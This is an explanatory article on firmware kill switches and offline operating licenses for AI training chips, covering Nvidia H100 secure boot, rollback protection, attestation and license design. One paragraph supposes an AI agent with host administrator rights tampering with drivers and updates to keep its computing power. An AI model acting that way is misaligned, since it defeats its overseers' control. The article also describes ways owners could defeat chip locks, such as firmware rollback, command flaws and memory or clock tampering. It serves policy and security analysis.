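# Firmware kill switches for AI training chips

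## What a chip-level kill switch is

A chip-level kill switch is a control inside an AI accelerator that stops the chip, or sharply slows it, unless the chip has a current authorization from an outside body. An accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of training AI models, such as an Nvidia data center GPU or a Google TPU. A firmware kill switch is built into the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs on the accelerator's own controllers and starts before any other computer can use the chip. The owner's computers cannot override the kill switch.

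Researchers have proposed such locks since early 2024, first to enforce US limits on chip exports, then also to support domestic regulation and international agreements to halt AI development. As far as public evidence shows, no one has put the idea into practice. Sharma (2026), whose newspaper column *'Kill switch'* is about fears of these devices, knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling a customer's chips over an export violation.

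### The cluster and the four parties

Developers typically train leading models on clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators of the class of Nvidia's H100, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Each server in a cluster contains a group of accelerators and a host, an ordinary computer with an operating system and drivers that sends the accelerators their work. A fast network connects the servers, because each chip computes a share of the training and must keep exchanging results with the others. Everything that reaches an accelerator, including any message from a regulator, passes through hosts and network equipment that the regulator does not control.

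A chip-level kill switch involves four parties. The vendor designs and sells the chip and writes its firmware. The operator runs the data center. The developer trains the model. One company can be all three, as Google is when it trains its Gemini models on TPUs in its own data centers. The fourth, the licensing authority, would sign the permissions that keep the chips running, but it does not exist yet. Proposals for who should fill the role vary widely. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

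### Signatures and keys

A chip that obeys permissions must be able to tell a real permission from a forged one. It can do this by checking a digital signature, which relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps one of them, the private key, secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the other, the public key, can check that a signature is authentic but cannot use that key to make one. Changing even a single digit of a signed message makes the check fail.

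This suits a chip held by an adversary because the chip stores only the public key. An owner who cuts it open and reads out everything inside learns nothing that would help forge a permission.

A firmware kill switch uses two private keys. The licensing authority's key signs operating licenses, messages that each let one chip run for a limited time or amount of work. The vendor's key signs the firmware, and a start-up check called secure boot keeps the chip from running firmware without that signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which the firmware file contains the authority's public key. The authority's control therefore depends on how the vendor's key is used. The vendor could sign a new version of the firmware with the lock removed, and so could a thief with the vendor's key or an employee acting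 alone.

### Why an "off" command fails

A kill switch that relies on an official sending a shutdown signal does not work against an unwilling owner, however good the cryptography. The signal has to travel over the owner's cables and through the owner's hosts, so the owner can unplug the cables or filter the signal at the hosts. If smugglers have moved the chips, the official does not even know where to send it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) rejects an "off" signal because there is no reliable way to reach chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. A switch that needed a live connection would also be a problem for honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues point out that many frontier developers want to cut their most sensitive systems off from outside networks to protect them from theft. Such a switch would force these developers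 to choose between security and compliance.

The workable form of kill switch is a dead-man's switch, named after the handle in a train cab that stops the train when the driver lets go. The chip is off by default. Each operating license adds to a usage allowance, the amount of work the chip may still do, and the chip halts when the allowance reaches zero. The authority turns chips off by no longer signing new licenses for them.

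The change of default also changes the owner's incentives, because an owner has every reason to block an "off" message but wants a license to arrive and will therefore deliver it. The authority does not have to trust the owner with the license, since the chip stops if the license is lost and the signature fails if it is edited. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip also generates a nonce, a number used once, for every request and accepts only a license issued for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old license. The owner can carry these messages by any route, even on a storage device in a van, which is why most of the literature calls this approach offline licensing.

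The dead-man's switch does not act at once, however. A chip that received a week's allowance on Monday can run until the following Monday, even if the authority learns on Tuesday that it should be stopped. Shorter licenses would reduce this delay, but they would also make every chip depend more on the authority's reliability, since a chip stops whether the authority has refused a license or its servers have failed. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection by other means. That is a sensible compromise for catching smugglers, but it is less suited to an emergency, when chips may need to stop sooner.

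Authorities who can find and enter a data center have a much simpler way to shut it down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging the building from its main and backup power, which outsiders could probably confirm from its power draw. Petrie grants that direct physical control of data centers is the most straightforward way to govern them. The case for a lock inside the chip is strongest when authorities lack that control because the chips have disappeared, are in another country, or belong to someone who will not let inspectors in.

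### Where the proposal came from

The idea grew out of American export policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, and the Commerce Department then asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models, hinting that chips with such features might escape the controls. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-end data center chip that would tie the chip's operation to a license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. It compared this to the product licenses that unlock commercial software. According to the report, an early version could go out as a firmware update to exported chips, while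 properly hardened hardware would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, made a similar proposal in 2024 and divided the mechanism into three parts: a license, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licensed amount runs out. O’Gara and colleagues cite an earlier commercial system, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock functions already present in their processors. Customers would try harder to defeat a government's lock, because breaking it on 10,000 accelerators would give them a supercomputer rather than an extra processor feature.

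Petrie intended his 2024 design to be the simplest version that could ship quickly, and he estimated that in the best case it could reach both new and already sold chips within a year. More than two years have passed since then. He later moved the lock from firmware into the silicon because he considered a firmware lock vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure.

### Three purposes

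People who favor a chip-level kill switch often want it for quite different purposes, and a lock that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

**Making smuggled and stolen chips worthless.** This was the original aim. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes how one smuggler reportedly got 2,400 AI chips into China. A Malaysian front company bought them through a reseller and kept them in a Malaysian data center to show inspectors, and the chips were moved to China afterwards. A dead-man's switch would have stopped those chips once their allowance expired. For this to work, each chip needs a permanent identity, so that a license for a machine still in Malaysia cannot unlock one in China, and somebody has to notice that the chips are gone. The lock must also resist physical tampering, because the new owner has the chip in hand and is beyond the reach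 of the exporting country's police.

In other respects, a kill switch meant to counter smuggling has looser requirements. A delay of some weeks before chips stop does little harm, and it hardly matters if a skilled laboratory can unlock a few chips by hand, as long as unlocking thousands costs too much. Much of the benefit would come from deterrence, before any chip stopped. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects the prospect of a withheld certificate to discourage diversion.

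A kill switch could **make large training runs conditional on a domestic permit**. The owner in this case is a known company with much to lose from being caught physically tampering with its chips, so the lock can be weaker. CNAS gives the example of a chip user who refuses to take part in a legally required verification process.

Targeting the lock is difficult because a permit concerns a training run, while a license in its simplest form concerns a chip. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, which accumulate in the same way whether the chip is training a new model, running one that answers a customer's question or simulating the weather. A regulator could license all the chips in a cluster based on the operator's declared use. As an alternative that requires more elaborate hardware, Petrie and colleagues propose a second processor, sealed in with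 the accelerator, that monitors its inputs and outputs and could require a license only for computations above a set size. Accidental shutdowns are also a more serious problem here than with contraband, because the affected chips belong to a lawful business.

**Enforcing an international pause.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a "Compute Pause Button", a standing ability to halt all training above an agreed amount of computation. Offline licensing is one component. The paper says licensing could not work alone, and compares hardware controls, chip tracing and legal force to the legs of a tripod.

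Enforcing a pause is the most demanding use. The lock would have to be in nearly every capable chip in the world, since any country with enough unlocked ones could carry on. Rival governments would have to accept the licensing authority, and none would accept one that another controlled. The lock might also have to withstand attacks by a state with its own chip engineers. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the design would have to be fully open to inspection, with a supply chain that every party could monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that manufacturers would have to harden the chips during production, so a quick update to existing chips would not be enough. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature.

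A firmware lock on today's chips might therefore be somewhat useful against smugglers, and more useful against a domestic company that would rather not break the law, but it is a poor basis for a pause between great powers.

### What it is not

Much of what the news calls a kill switch, or a step toward one, only provides information. In location verification, servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Nvidia has a system like this, Fleet Intelligence, on more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company will now require it of non-American "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips. A chip found in the wrong country keeps running until someone acts. Mujtaba's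 *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reports that when Nvidia introduced location software for these GPUs, it took care to deny that the service contained a kill switch. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also have chipmakers track chips and issue notifications, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

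Tracking and locking can work together. For example, an authority might refuse to renew the license of any chip that fails to prove its location, which would cause the chip to lock.

The wider debate about "AI kill switches" also causes confusion, because the term covers many levels of intervention. These range from blocking a network address or a customer's access to a model up to disconnecting a data center, and a different owner has to act at each level (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, works at the level of the company. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a firm to slow or shut down its system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The firm's own staff would still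 have to carry out the order, whereas a lock in the chip is meant for the case in which they won't.

An operating license differs from an export license, which is a government's permission to sell a chip abroad. An export license gives no control over the chip once it has left the country.

Whether a chip-level kill switch could govern AI training depends on two things. The first is whether locks on individual chips can control a cluster of 100,000 chips whose owner has physical access to the hardware and good reason to break the locks. The second is whether the vendors, operators, developers and governments who would have to build and run the locks would do so faithfully, when some of them would lose money every time the locks worked.

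## How a chip can refuse orders from its host

An accelerator takes its work from the host but starts up and manages itself. A data center GPU has several small processors that run the chip's firmware, separate from the thousands of arithmetic units that do the training. A firmware kill switch would be another program on these small processors. It could refuse the host's orders only if the host cannot change what those processors run.

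The best public evidence on this comes from Nvidia's confidential computing, a mode designed to hide a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the server. Nvidia has offered it since the H100, a chip in its Hopper generation. The mode requires a chip that the server's administrators cannot subvert. Nvidia publishes only part of the design, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest from patents, a forum post by an Nvidia engineer and experiments on an H100 server.

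### From power-on to the first computation

Nvidia fixes some parts of an H100 permanently at the factory. It burns a unique secret key into fuses in each GPU's silicon, and nobody can rewrite the boot ROM, the first program the chip runs. These parts are the root of trust, which checks whatever the chip loads next. Some boards have a second root of trust, a controller made by Microchip that sits beside the GPU.

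Everything after the root of trust can be replaced. The card's start-up firmware sits in a rewritable memory chip on the board, and anyone with administrator rights on the host can overwrite it. When the power comes on, the boot ROM checks the signature on the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, the first small processor to start. The Microchip controller, if the board has one, also checks the signature. This secure boot check stops replacement firmware from running unless it has Nvidia's signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware blocks changes to the firmware from when it loads until the next reset. It describes the same protection for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

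Secure boot alone would not keep a lock in place, because old firmware still has a valid signature. Suppose Nvidia adds a license check in version 12. Nvidia also signed version 11, which has no check, so an operator could reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 12, the chip rejects anything older. According to Nvidia's product brief for one H100 model, which Petrie quotes in the 2024 firmware design, the external controller provides rollback protection. The controller also handles key revocation, which stops the chip from accepting a signing key that has leaked.

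Cards that look alike can have different security features. During a parts shortage, Nvidia sold versions of the A100 and five other cards from its earlier Ampere generation without the external controller. According to its customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these versions kept secure boot and rollback protection, which the GPU's own root of trust provides, but lost key revocation and firmware attestation. A licensing authority would therefore need to know the exact board as well as the chip.

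The next piece of firmware comes from the host. It runs on the GPU System Processor, the H100's main controller, and Nvidia ships it in the same package as the driver. Gu and colleagues traced how it gets into the chip. The driver unpacks a small loader and the main program into ordinary host memory, where an administrator could tamper with them. It then sends the Foundation Security Processor the loader's address, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader, verifies the signature and lets the loader run. The loader then copies the main program into the GPU's memory and checks it too. Because the chip checks its own copy, later changes in host memory have no effect. The public key must also match a value already in the chip. Otherwise an attacker could sign altered firmware with a different key and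 send that key with it.

This arrangement gives the operator some choice of firmware, because an old driver comes with old firmware that still has a valid signature. Nvidia's brief describes rollback protection for the memory chip on the board. A lock in the main firmware would need the same protection, or an operator could remove it by installing a driver that predates the lock.

Once the main firmware is running, the driver connects to it. In confidential mode, the driver and the chip first agree on encryption keys, and the customer's software requests an attestation report, a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware. Programs can run only after the report passes. Petrie would put the license check right after secure boot, so that a chip without a valid license would return an error message instead of running any computation. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept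 would take three months of work and a more robust version six.

### What someone in control of the host can do

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's operating system, can overwrite the GPU's firmware memory, and can detach the GPU or pull it out of the server. Against a lock in the chip's firmware, control of the host would have these effects:

| Action | Result if secure boot and rollback protection hold |
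|---|---|
| Install an altered driver | The driver runs, but it cannot rewrite the lock |
| Load altered firmware | The chip does not start it |
| Load old firmware signed by Nvidia | The chip starts it only if the rollback counter allows that version |
| Refuse a firmware update | The chip keeps its current version, with any flaws in it |
| Cut the network | The chip runs until its usage allowance is gone |
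| Reset the chip | The chip repeats its start-up checks; in Petrie's basic design, a power-off also wipes out the unused allowance |
| Withhold a license | The chip stops when its allowance is gone |

Several of these actions only stop the chip. Nvidia doesn't claim that its confidential computing mode prevents this, because whoever controls a server can always cut the power. Being easy to stop is a weakness in confidential computing but harmless for a dead-man's switch, because a stopped chip can't train a model.

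Confidential computing also differs from a kill switch in that it trusts the customer. It protects the customer from the server's owner and gives the customer's software full rights to configure the GPU. With a kill switch, the customer may be the attacker, and encrypting the traffic between driver and chip does not help against someone who controls the driver. Of its features, secure boot, the fused key and attestation carry over to a kill switch.

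An operator who wants to defeat the lock has every power listed in the table, as well as physical possession of the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of Nvidia's protections.

An intruder who breaks in over the network has the same software powers as the operator but cannot touch the hardware. One way in is the baseboard management controller, a small second computer in the server that lets technicians update firmware and control the power remotely. The operator can limit an intruder's options in advance. The Ampere cards, for example, have a setting that disables firmware updates through the host. The license lock does little against an intruder who only wants free computing time, because the operator keeps supplying licenses. A saboteur could stop a cluster by deleting its licenses, although someone with that much access could also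 turn the machines off.

An AI agent with administrator rights on the host is in much the same position as an intruder. It could change drivers, block updates and forward license requests, but it could not sign firmware or issue itself a license. The chip accepts a valid license whether a person or a program delivers it, so the lock alone would not stop the agent. Someone would have to notice a problem and get the licensing authority to stop signing licenses. The agent would keep its computing power until the allowance ran out, but it could not prevent that shutdown just by taking over the host's software.

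All three could look for a flaw in the firmware. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, point out that secure boot proves firmware is authentic but doesn't prove it is free of vulnerabilities. The host has many chances to find one, because the driver constantly sends commands to the main firmware. The researchers extracted the codes for 1,588 commands from Nvidia's development kit. If the firmware mishandled even one of them, a malicious command might switch off the lock in a running chip without changing the signed file.

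Nvidia could fix such a flaw, but an operator could decline the update. Under CNAS's proposal, the security module would block any chip without up-to-date firmware, so users would have to install the fix.

### Checking the license in the driver or in the firmware

A license check in the driver would be easier to build, and Nvidia already sells something close to one. Its vGPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one) share a GPU. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, the driver requests a license over the network when a virtual machine boots, but the GPU starts at full capability with or without one. After 20 minutes without a license, the software caps the display at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames per second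 and CUDA stops working. Full performance returns once the machine acquires a license, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

This suits paying customers, whose desktops should keep working when a license server is down, but it would make a poor kill switch. The countdown starts when the virtual machine boots and loads the driver, so a machine that restarts every day should never reach the 24-hour limit. On Linux, the administrator of a physical GPU enters the license type in a text file. For some uses, Nvidia relies on the contract alone, and its status command reports the product as licensed even if the machine has no license.

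The bigger weakness is that the operator controls the driver. Gu and colleagues modified Nvidia's open-source kernel driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, and the GPU still worked. An operator could delete a license check from such a driver in the same way. The researchers had no such access to the GPU's firmware, which is closed and signed, so they had to infer its behavior from outside.

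A check in the driver might be enough for a company that intends to obey the law and only needs to keep its licenses in order, but anyone determined to keep training would remove it. To get past a check in the firmware, they would have to find a flaw, steal a signing key or attack the hardware.

### What the lock depends on

Secure boot has to be impossible to skip. Engineers need ways to look inside a faulty chip, but a debug mode that let unsigned code run would also let an owner remove the lock. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk favoring time-limited licenses for AI chips, Congressman Bill Foster said he had not fully resolved this issue. He found that Nvidia's public documents "sort of go both ways" on a debug mode that appears to bypass secure boot. He wanted no such mode on exported chips and thought Nvidia could probably rule it out through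 its choice of firmware.

Current documents only partly settle the question. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging electronics, which leaves open whether JTAG works outside that mode. They also describe a developer mode, but it exposes only the chip's performance counters and keeps the encryption on. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields in its attestation results, includes one field for whether secure boot is on and another for the GPU's debug status. The secure boot field can be "false", which suggests that some chips can run without secure boot, though these may only be engineering samples.

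A flaw that became public in September 2025 shows that debug settings matter on real servers. A misconfiguration in the start-up firmware of Nvidia's HGX and DGX servers could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level, according to CIRCL's vulnerability database entry *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025). It affected Hopper systems up to firmware version 1.7.1 and Blackwell systems up to 1.2.0. *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity as medium (4.2) and lists denial of service as the possible result. Neither entry mentions a way around secure boot.

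According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company no longer supports a return to the affected Hopper versions: users of its secure modes who have moved to version 1.8.0 or later are not supported in going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. That may mean that the rollback counter blocks the old versions, or only that Nvidia will not help anyone who installs them. None of these documents describes or rules out a debug mode that skips secure boot on an H100 in normal use. Foster's worry is therefore unresolved, and an authority would need a clear answer from Nvidia before relying on a firmware lock.

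The lock also needs memory that the host cannot write to, because it has to record which licenses it has used. An ordinary flash chip on the board is not safe for this. Even if the firmware signed its records, an owner could copy the memory before using a license and restore it afterward, making the license look new. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in spare fuses, which nobody can reset. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, which would limit how many licenses it could accept in its lifetime.

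The allowance also needs protection while the chip is running. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16-megabyte window through which a host can read an H100's control registers, which hold the chip's settings. About 8 percent of the roughly 4.2 million locations returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode, where a firewall hid nearly all of them. Administrators can turn confidential mode off, however, and when the firewall is off they can freely change the registers and the GPU's memory. The firmware would therefore have to store the allowance somewhere the host can't access in any mode.

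A license that expires on a certain date requires a trusted clock, because the host could otherwise give the chip a false date. Foster suggests a trusted time source on the internet or a trusted timer inside the GPU module, which he says Nvidia's modules already have. In his example, the chip checks a six-month license every time it boots. A chip that never rebooted would avoid that check, so the firmware would have to repeat it during operation. Petrie avoids dates by counting the chip's own clock cycles. The counter then needs protection, and the H100's existing performance counters are a weak basis for a secure counter. Ansari notes that they are accessible through firmware interfaces and are meant for debugging, not resisting tampering.

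Attestation would let an authority check a chip's firmware from a distance. The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The chip signs the report with a key that it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia, and the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia supplies. The operator can pass the report to the authority but can't alter it. But the authority depends on Nvidia for both the certificates and the reference values.

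A clean report covers only the firmware a chip is running at the time. A chip could run version 12, which has the lock, on the day of the report and return to version 11 the next day if nobody had raised its rollback counter. Petrie therefore wants the report to include the counter's value, and suggests adding a field for it if Nvidia's reports do not already have one. The factory can raise the counter on new chips before they are sold. If a chip is already in a data center, its owner has to install the locked firmware and raise the counter, so the lock can work against the owner only after the owner has agreed to it once.

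## How an operating license is issued, checked and used up

Petrie's 2024 firmware design describes an operating license in enough detail to follow it from the owner's application to the moment the chip stops. The license is a small file with four parts:

- the device ID, a permanent number that identifies one chip
- the license ID, a serial number that goes up with each new license
- the number of clock cycles the chip may run
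- the licensing authority's signature on the other three parts

To apply, the owner reads the device IDs off the chips and sends them to the authority. Petrie thinks email or a simple web portal would be enough. The authority could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and how they will be used. If it approves the application, it signs a license for each chip, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 100,000 licenses. Petrie would let the vendor distribute the licenses from its existing servers, though only the authority could sign them.

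### What the chip does with a license

The owner loads the file into the chip's memory. The chip looks there for a license each time it starts, right after secure boot, and again whenever its allowance runs out. It accepts a license only if four things are true:

1. The device ID matches the chip's own. Otherwise one license could unlock thousands of chips.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
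3. The number of cycles is reasonable, which at a minimum means that it isn't negative.
4. The signature fits the contents and comes from the authority's key.

A chip accepts a license only if its ID is higher than that of the last license it used. If it last used license 30, it will accept license 31 once and reject it from then on. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any ID lower than the last one it used. Taken literally, that rule would let an owner reuse license 31 forever, because an equal ID isn't lower. The chip also has to use its licenses in order, because using license 33 first would make 31 and 32 unusable. Firmware that holds several licenses should therefore start with the lowest.

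The check on the number of cycles protects against the authority's mistakes. An owner can't change the number without invalidating the signature, but the authority might sign a faulty file, and badly written software can misread a negative number as a very large positive one. An upper limit would make sense for the same reason.

If no license passes, the chip refuses to compute. If one passes, the chip records the license ID as used and then adds the cycles to its allowance. If it added the cycles first, an owner who found a way to block the record could use the same license repeatedly. In the 2025 paper, Petrie notes that writing to one-time memory may depend on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might be able to disable. The firmware should therefore confirm that the record exists before it adds the cycles.

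As the chip works, the firmware subtracts the cycles used from the allowance. It has to compare usage with the allowance often, and Petrie suggests tying the comparison to an operation that the chip performs constantly and that is hard to turn off. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. Ideally it would already have one in memory, so that a lawful user's work isn't interrupted. Under the 2024 RAND proposal, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose license has expired instead falls to 1 percent of its computing performance. For someone training a model, that is little better than a halt, since a day's work would take more than three months.

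### How long one license lasts

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, would use up the license in 10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days. An operator can make the license last longer by slowing the clock, but this doesn't increase the total work the chip can do under it.

A license that short may be impractical on existing chips, because the simplest counter burns one of the chip's few spare fuses for each license. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and has to last five years, each license must cover about 18 days (1,825 days ÷ 100), or about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at the same speed. With 10 fuses, each license would have to last about six months.

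Even the 18-day figure assumes that nobody turns the chip off. Powering off erases the unused allowance, so the chip needs a new license, and uses another fuse, each time it restarts. If an operator shuts the chip down for maintenance every 30 days, the chip uses up one 18-day license, starts a second and loses the rest of it. At two fuses every 30 days, the 100 fuses last 1,500 days, or a little over four years. After that the chip cannot record another license and stops working, even if its owner has obeyed the law.

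Better memory would solve this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds just enough charge to copy the current count into flash memory as the power fails. It isn't clear that any chip now in use has spare memory that the host can't write to.

### Three ways to stop reuse

The stored counter needs very little communication, because once the authority has the device IDs, it can sign licenses without hearing from the chips again. The drawbacks are that the counter requires fuses and that owners might save up licenses.

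For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes including a nonce, a new random number, in each license request. The chip can then recognize an old license without keeping a permanent record. Petrie calculates in the 2025 paper that a new 128-bit nonce has about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones. The method requires a good random number generator, because an owner who could make the chip repeat a nonce could also reuse an old license.

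Nonces make it harder to restart a cluster after a power cut, because each license can be created only after the chip sends a request. All 100,000 chips must send a request and receive a license before training resumes, so the cluster stays down if the authority's servers are down. With a stored counter, a technician can restart the cluster using licenses already on hand.

Nonces also require data to leave the data center. A single 128-bit nonce is only 16 bytes. Petrie's 2025 design puts many separate locks on each chip, and he estimates its nonce traffic at about 10 kilobytes. That is still tiny, but he acknowledges that it may raise fears of leaks, especially in data centers cut off from outside networks.

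If a license has an expiry date, as Foster's six-month license does, the owner may reuse it as often as they like until then. Restarting the chip does not use up the license, and the chip burns no fuses.

An expiry date works only if the clock is accurate. The clock has to keep time while the chip is unplugged, so it needs a battery, and it has to resist an owner's attempts to slow it. O'Gara and colleagues mention interference with the power supply and changes in the chip's environment as possible attacks. A clock running at half speed would turn Foster's six months into a year. Petrie's cycle counter avoids this problem because it only has to work while the chip is running.

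An authority could combine a limit on cycles with a deadline for activation. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a real-time clock would make such deadlines possible. A license might then be good for 10^15 cycles, but only if the chip starts using it by the end of the month.

### Stockpiling

The license ID prevents an owner from using a license twice, but not from saving it for later. Suppose the authority issues a license for each week, and the owner runs the chips only every other week. After a year, the owner has 26 unused licenses for each chip. If the authority then stops signing, the cluster can run for another six months. The saved licenses don't expire, because each one allows a set number of cycles rather than days.

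To prevent hoarding, Petrie proposes making owners prove that they have used their old licenses before they get new ones. The chip would include its license record in an attestation report, and the authority would sign another license only if the record had changed since the last one. Nvidia would have to add that record to its reports, since today's chips don't use licenses. Owners also couldn't hoard by loading many licenses onto a chip at once. In the 2024 design, a chip takes a new license only at start-up or when its allowance reaches zero, so it never holds more than one license's worth of cycles.

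The remedy removes part of the stored counter's advantage, because a report now has to leave the data center before each renewal, much as a nonce would. The counter is still better after a power cut, because the owner can restart from a small stock of licenses that the authority knows about.

Nonces prevent an owner from stockpiling unused licenses outside the chip. However, each valid license in Petrie's 2025 design adds to the chip's allowance, so an owner might build up a large balance inside the chip by requesting licenses early and often. The authority would have to limit how often it issues licenses to each chip. An expiry date deals with hoarding most directly, because saved licenses expire too.

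### How long a license should be

Short licenses make a refusal take effect sooner, but they leave lawful users more exposed to faults at the authority. If licenses lasted one day and chips held no spares, a one-day outage at the authority would stop every licensed chip.

Operators will therefore want a reserve, and a sensible authority would allow one. But a reserve that keeps a hospital's cluster running through a week-long outage also gives a smuggler an extra week of use.

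Suppose the authority signs a new license whenever a chip is down to its last week of authorized running time. Just after signing, the chip has that week in reserve plus one full license. If the authority discovers a violation at that moment, it has to wait for both to run out, which is the longest possible delay. The shortest delay is the reserve alone, when the authority discovers the violation just before it would have signed a new license. The table assumes that the chips run without interruption.

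| License length | Fuses needed for five years | Longest run after refusal, no reserve | Longest run after refusal, one-week reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,825 | 1 day | 8 days |
| 1 week | 261 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 18 days | about 100 | 18 days | 25 days |
| 6 months | 10 | 6 months | 6 months and a week |

Short licenses with a reserve do better than long licenses. An operator with one-day licenses and seven spares can survive the same week-long outage as one with 18-day licenses and a week's reserve, but a refusal takes effect at least two weeks sooner in the worst case. Making licenses shorter than a day would gain very little, because the reserve would account for nearly all of the delay before a refusal takes effect. Limited memory prevents daily licenses on existing chips. Petrie's 2025 paper allows about 2,000 one-time bits for daily licenses over five years, which is easy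 to include in a new chip but probably far more than an H100 has free.

After a refusal, a cluster can still do a great deal of computing in the time it has left. Suppose each of 100,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Together they perform 10^25 operations in just under three days. Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than that. On 18-day licenses with a week's reserve, the cluster could perform more than eight times 10^25 operations before it had to stop. The lock would still interrupt a run that needed three months on this cluster, but not one that was two weeks from finishing or a smaller one that the owner started on the day of the refusal.

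The authority can vary the length of licenses, because each one has a field for the number of cycles. It could give a long-established American cloud company several months at a time and a new reseller in a smuggling hub only a week. It could also issue shorter licenses to everyone as risks grow, though this would take effect only as the old ones ran out, and it would burn fuses faster. Petrie and colleagues have a similar adjustment in mind for their more elaborate chips, which would stop unless they installed a firmware update every three months or so. The rule makers could shorten or lengthen that interval.

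They also suggest making a lapse less harmful by letting a chip without a current license fall back to a short list of permitted uses, such as work in clusters too small to be dangerous or running models that the authorities have already approved as safe. An outage would then halt new training but leave many ordinary services running, so the authority could use shorter licenses and smaller reserves. But the fallback rules would be very hard to change later, so a loophole in them might stay open for the life of the chip.

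Frequent renewal can also help regulators enforce reporting requirements. Foster expects governments to require reports from the owners of large clusters, and an owner who stopped reporting would have to explain why at the next renewal. With six-month licenses, renewal would come up twice a year.

### What the meter should count

Petrie chose clock cycles mainly because they are simple. Every AI chip can count them, and they approximate time in use, a measure that is easy to write into a regulation. A chip is also likely to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. The drawback for the user is that a chip waiting for data uses up its license as fast as one running at full capacity.

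Al Ramiah and colleagues would meter operations, the individual calculations that make up a training run. This would track the chip's work more closely than metering time, and an idle chip wouldn't use up its license. It would also use the same unit as the EU's legal threshold. The H100's existing performance counters are unsuitable because users can reset them. O’Gara and colleagues propose a secure meter that resets only when the rules allow, for example at renewal. The meter would also have to cover all of the chip's arithmetic. If it counted only floating-point calculations, which handle numbers with fractions, a developer could move work to the units that handle whole numbers.

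Time is the least precise measure of how much of a license has been used. A six-month license permits any workload at any speed for six months, and it runs down even when the chip is in storage.

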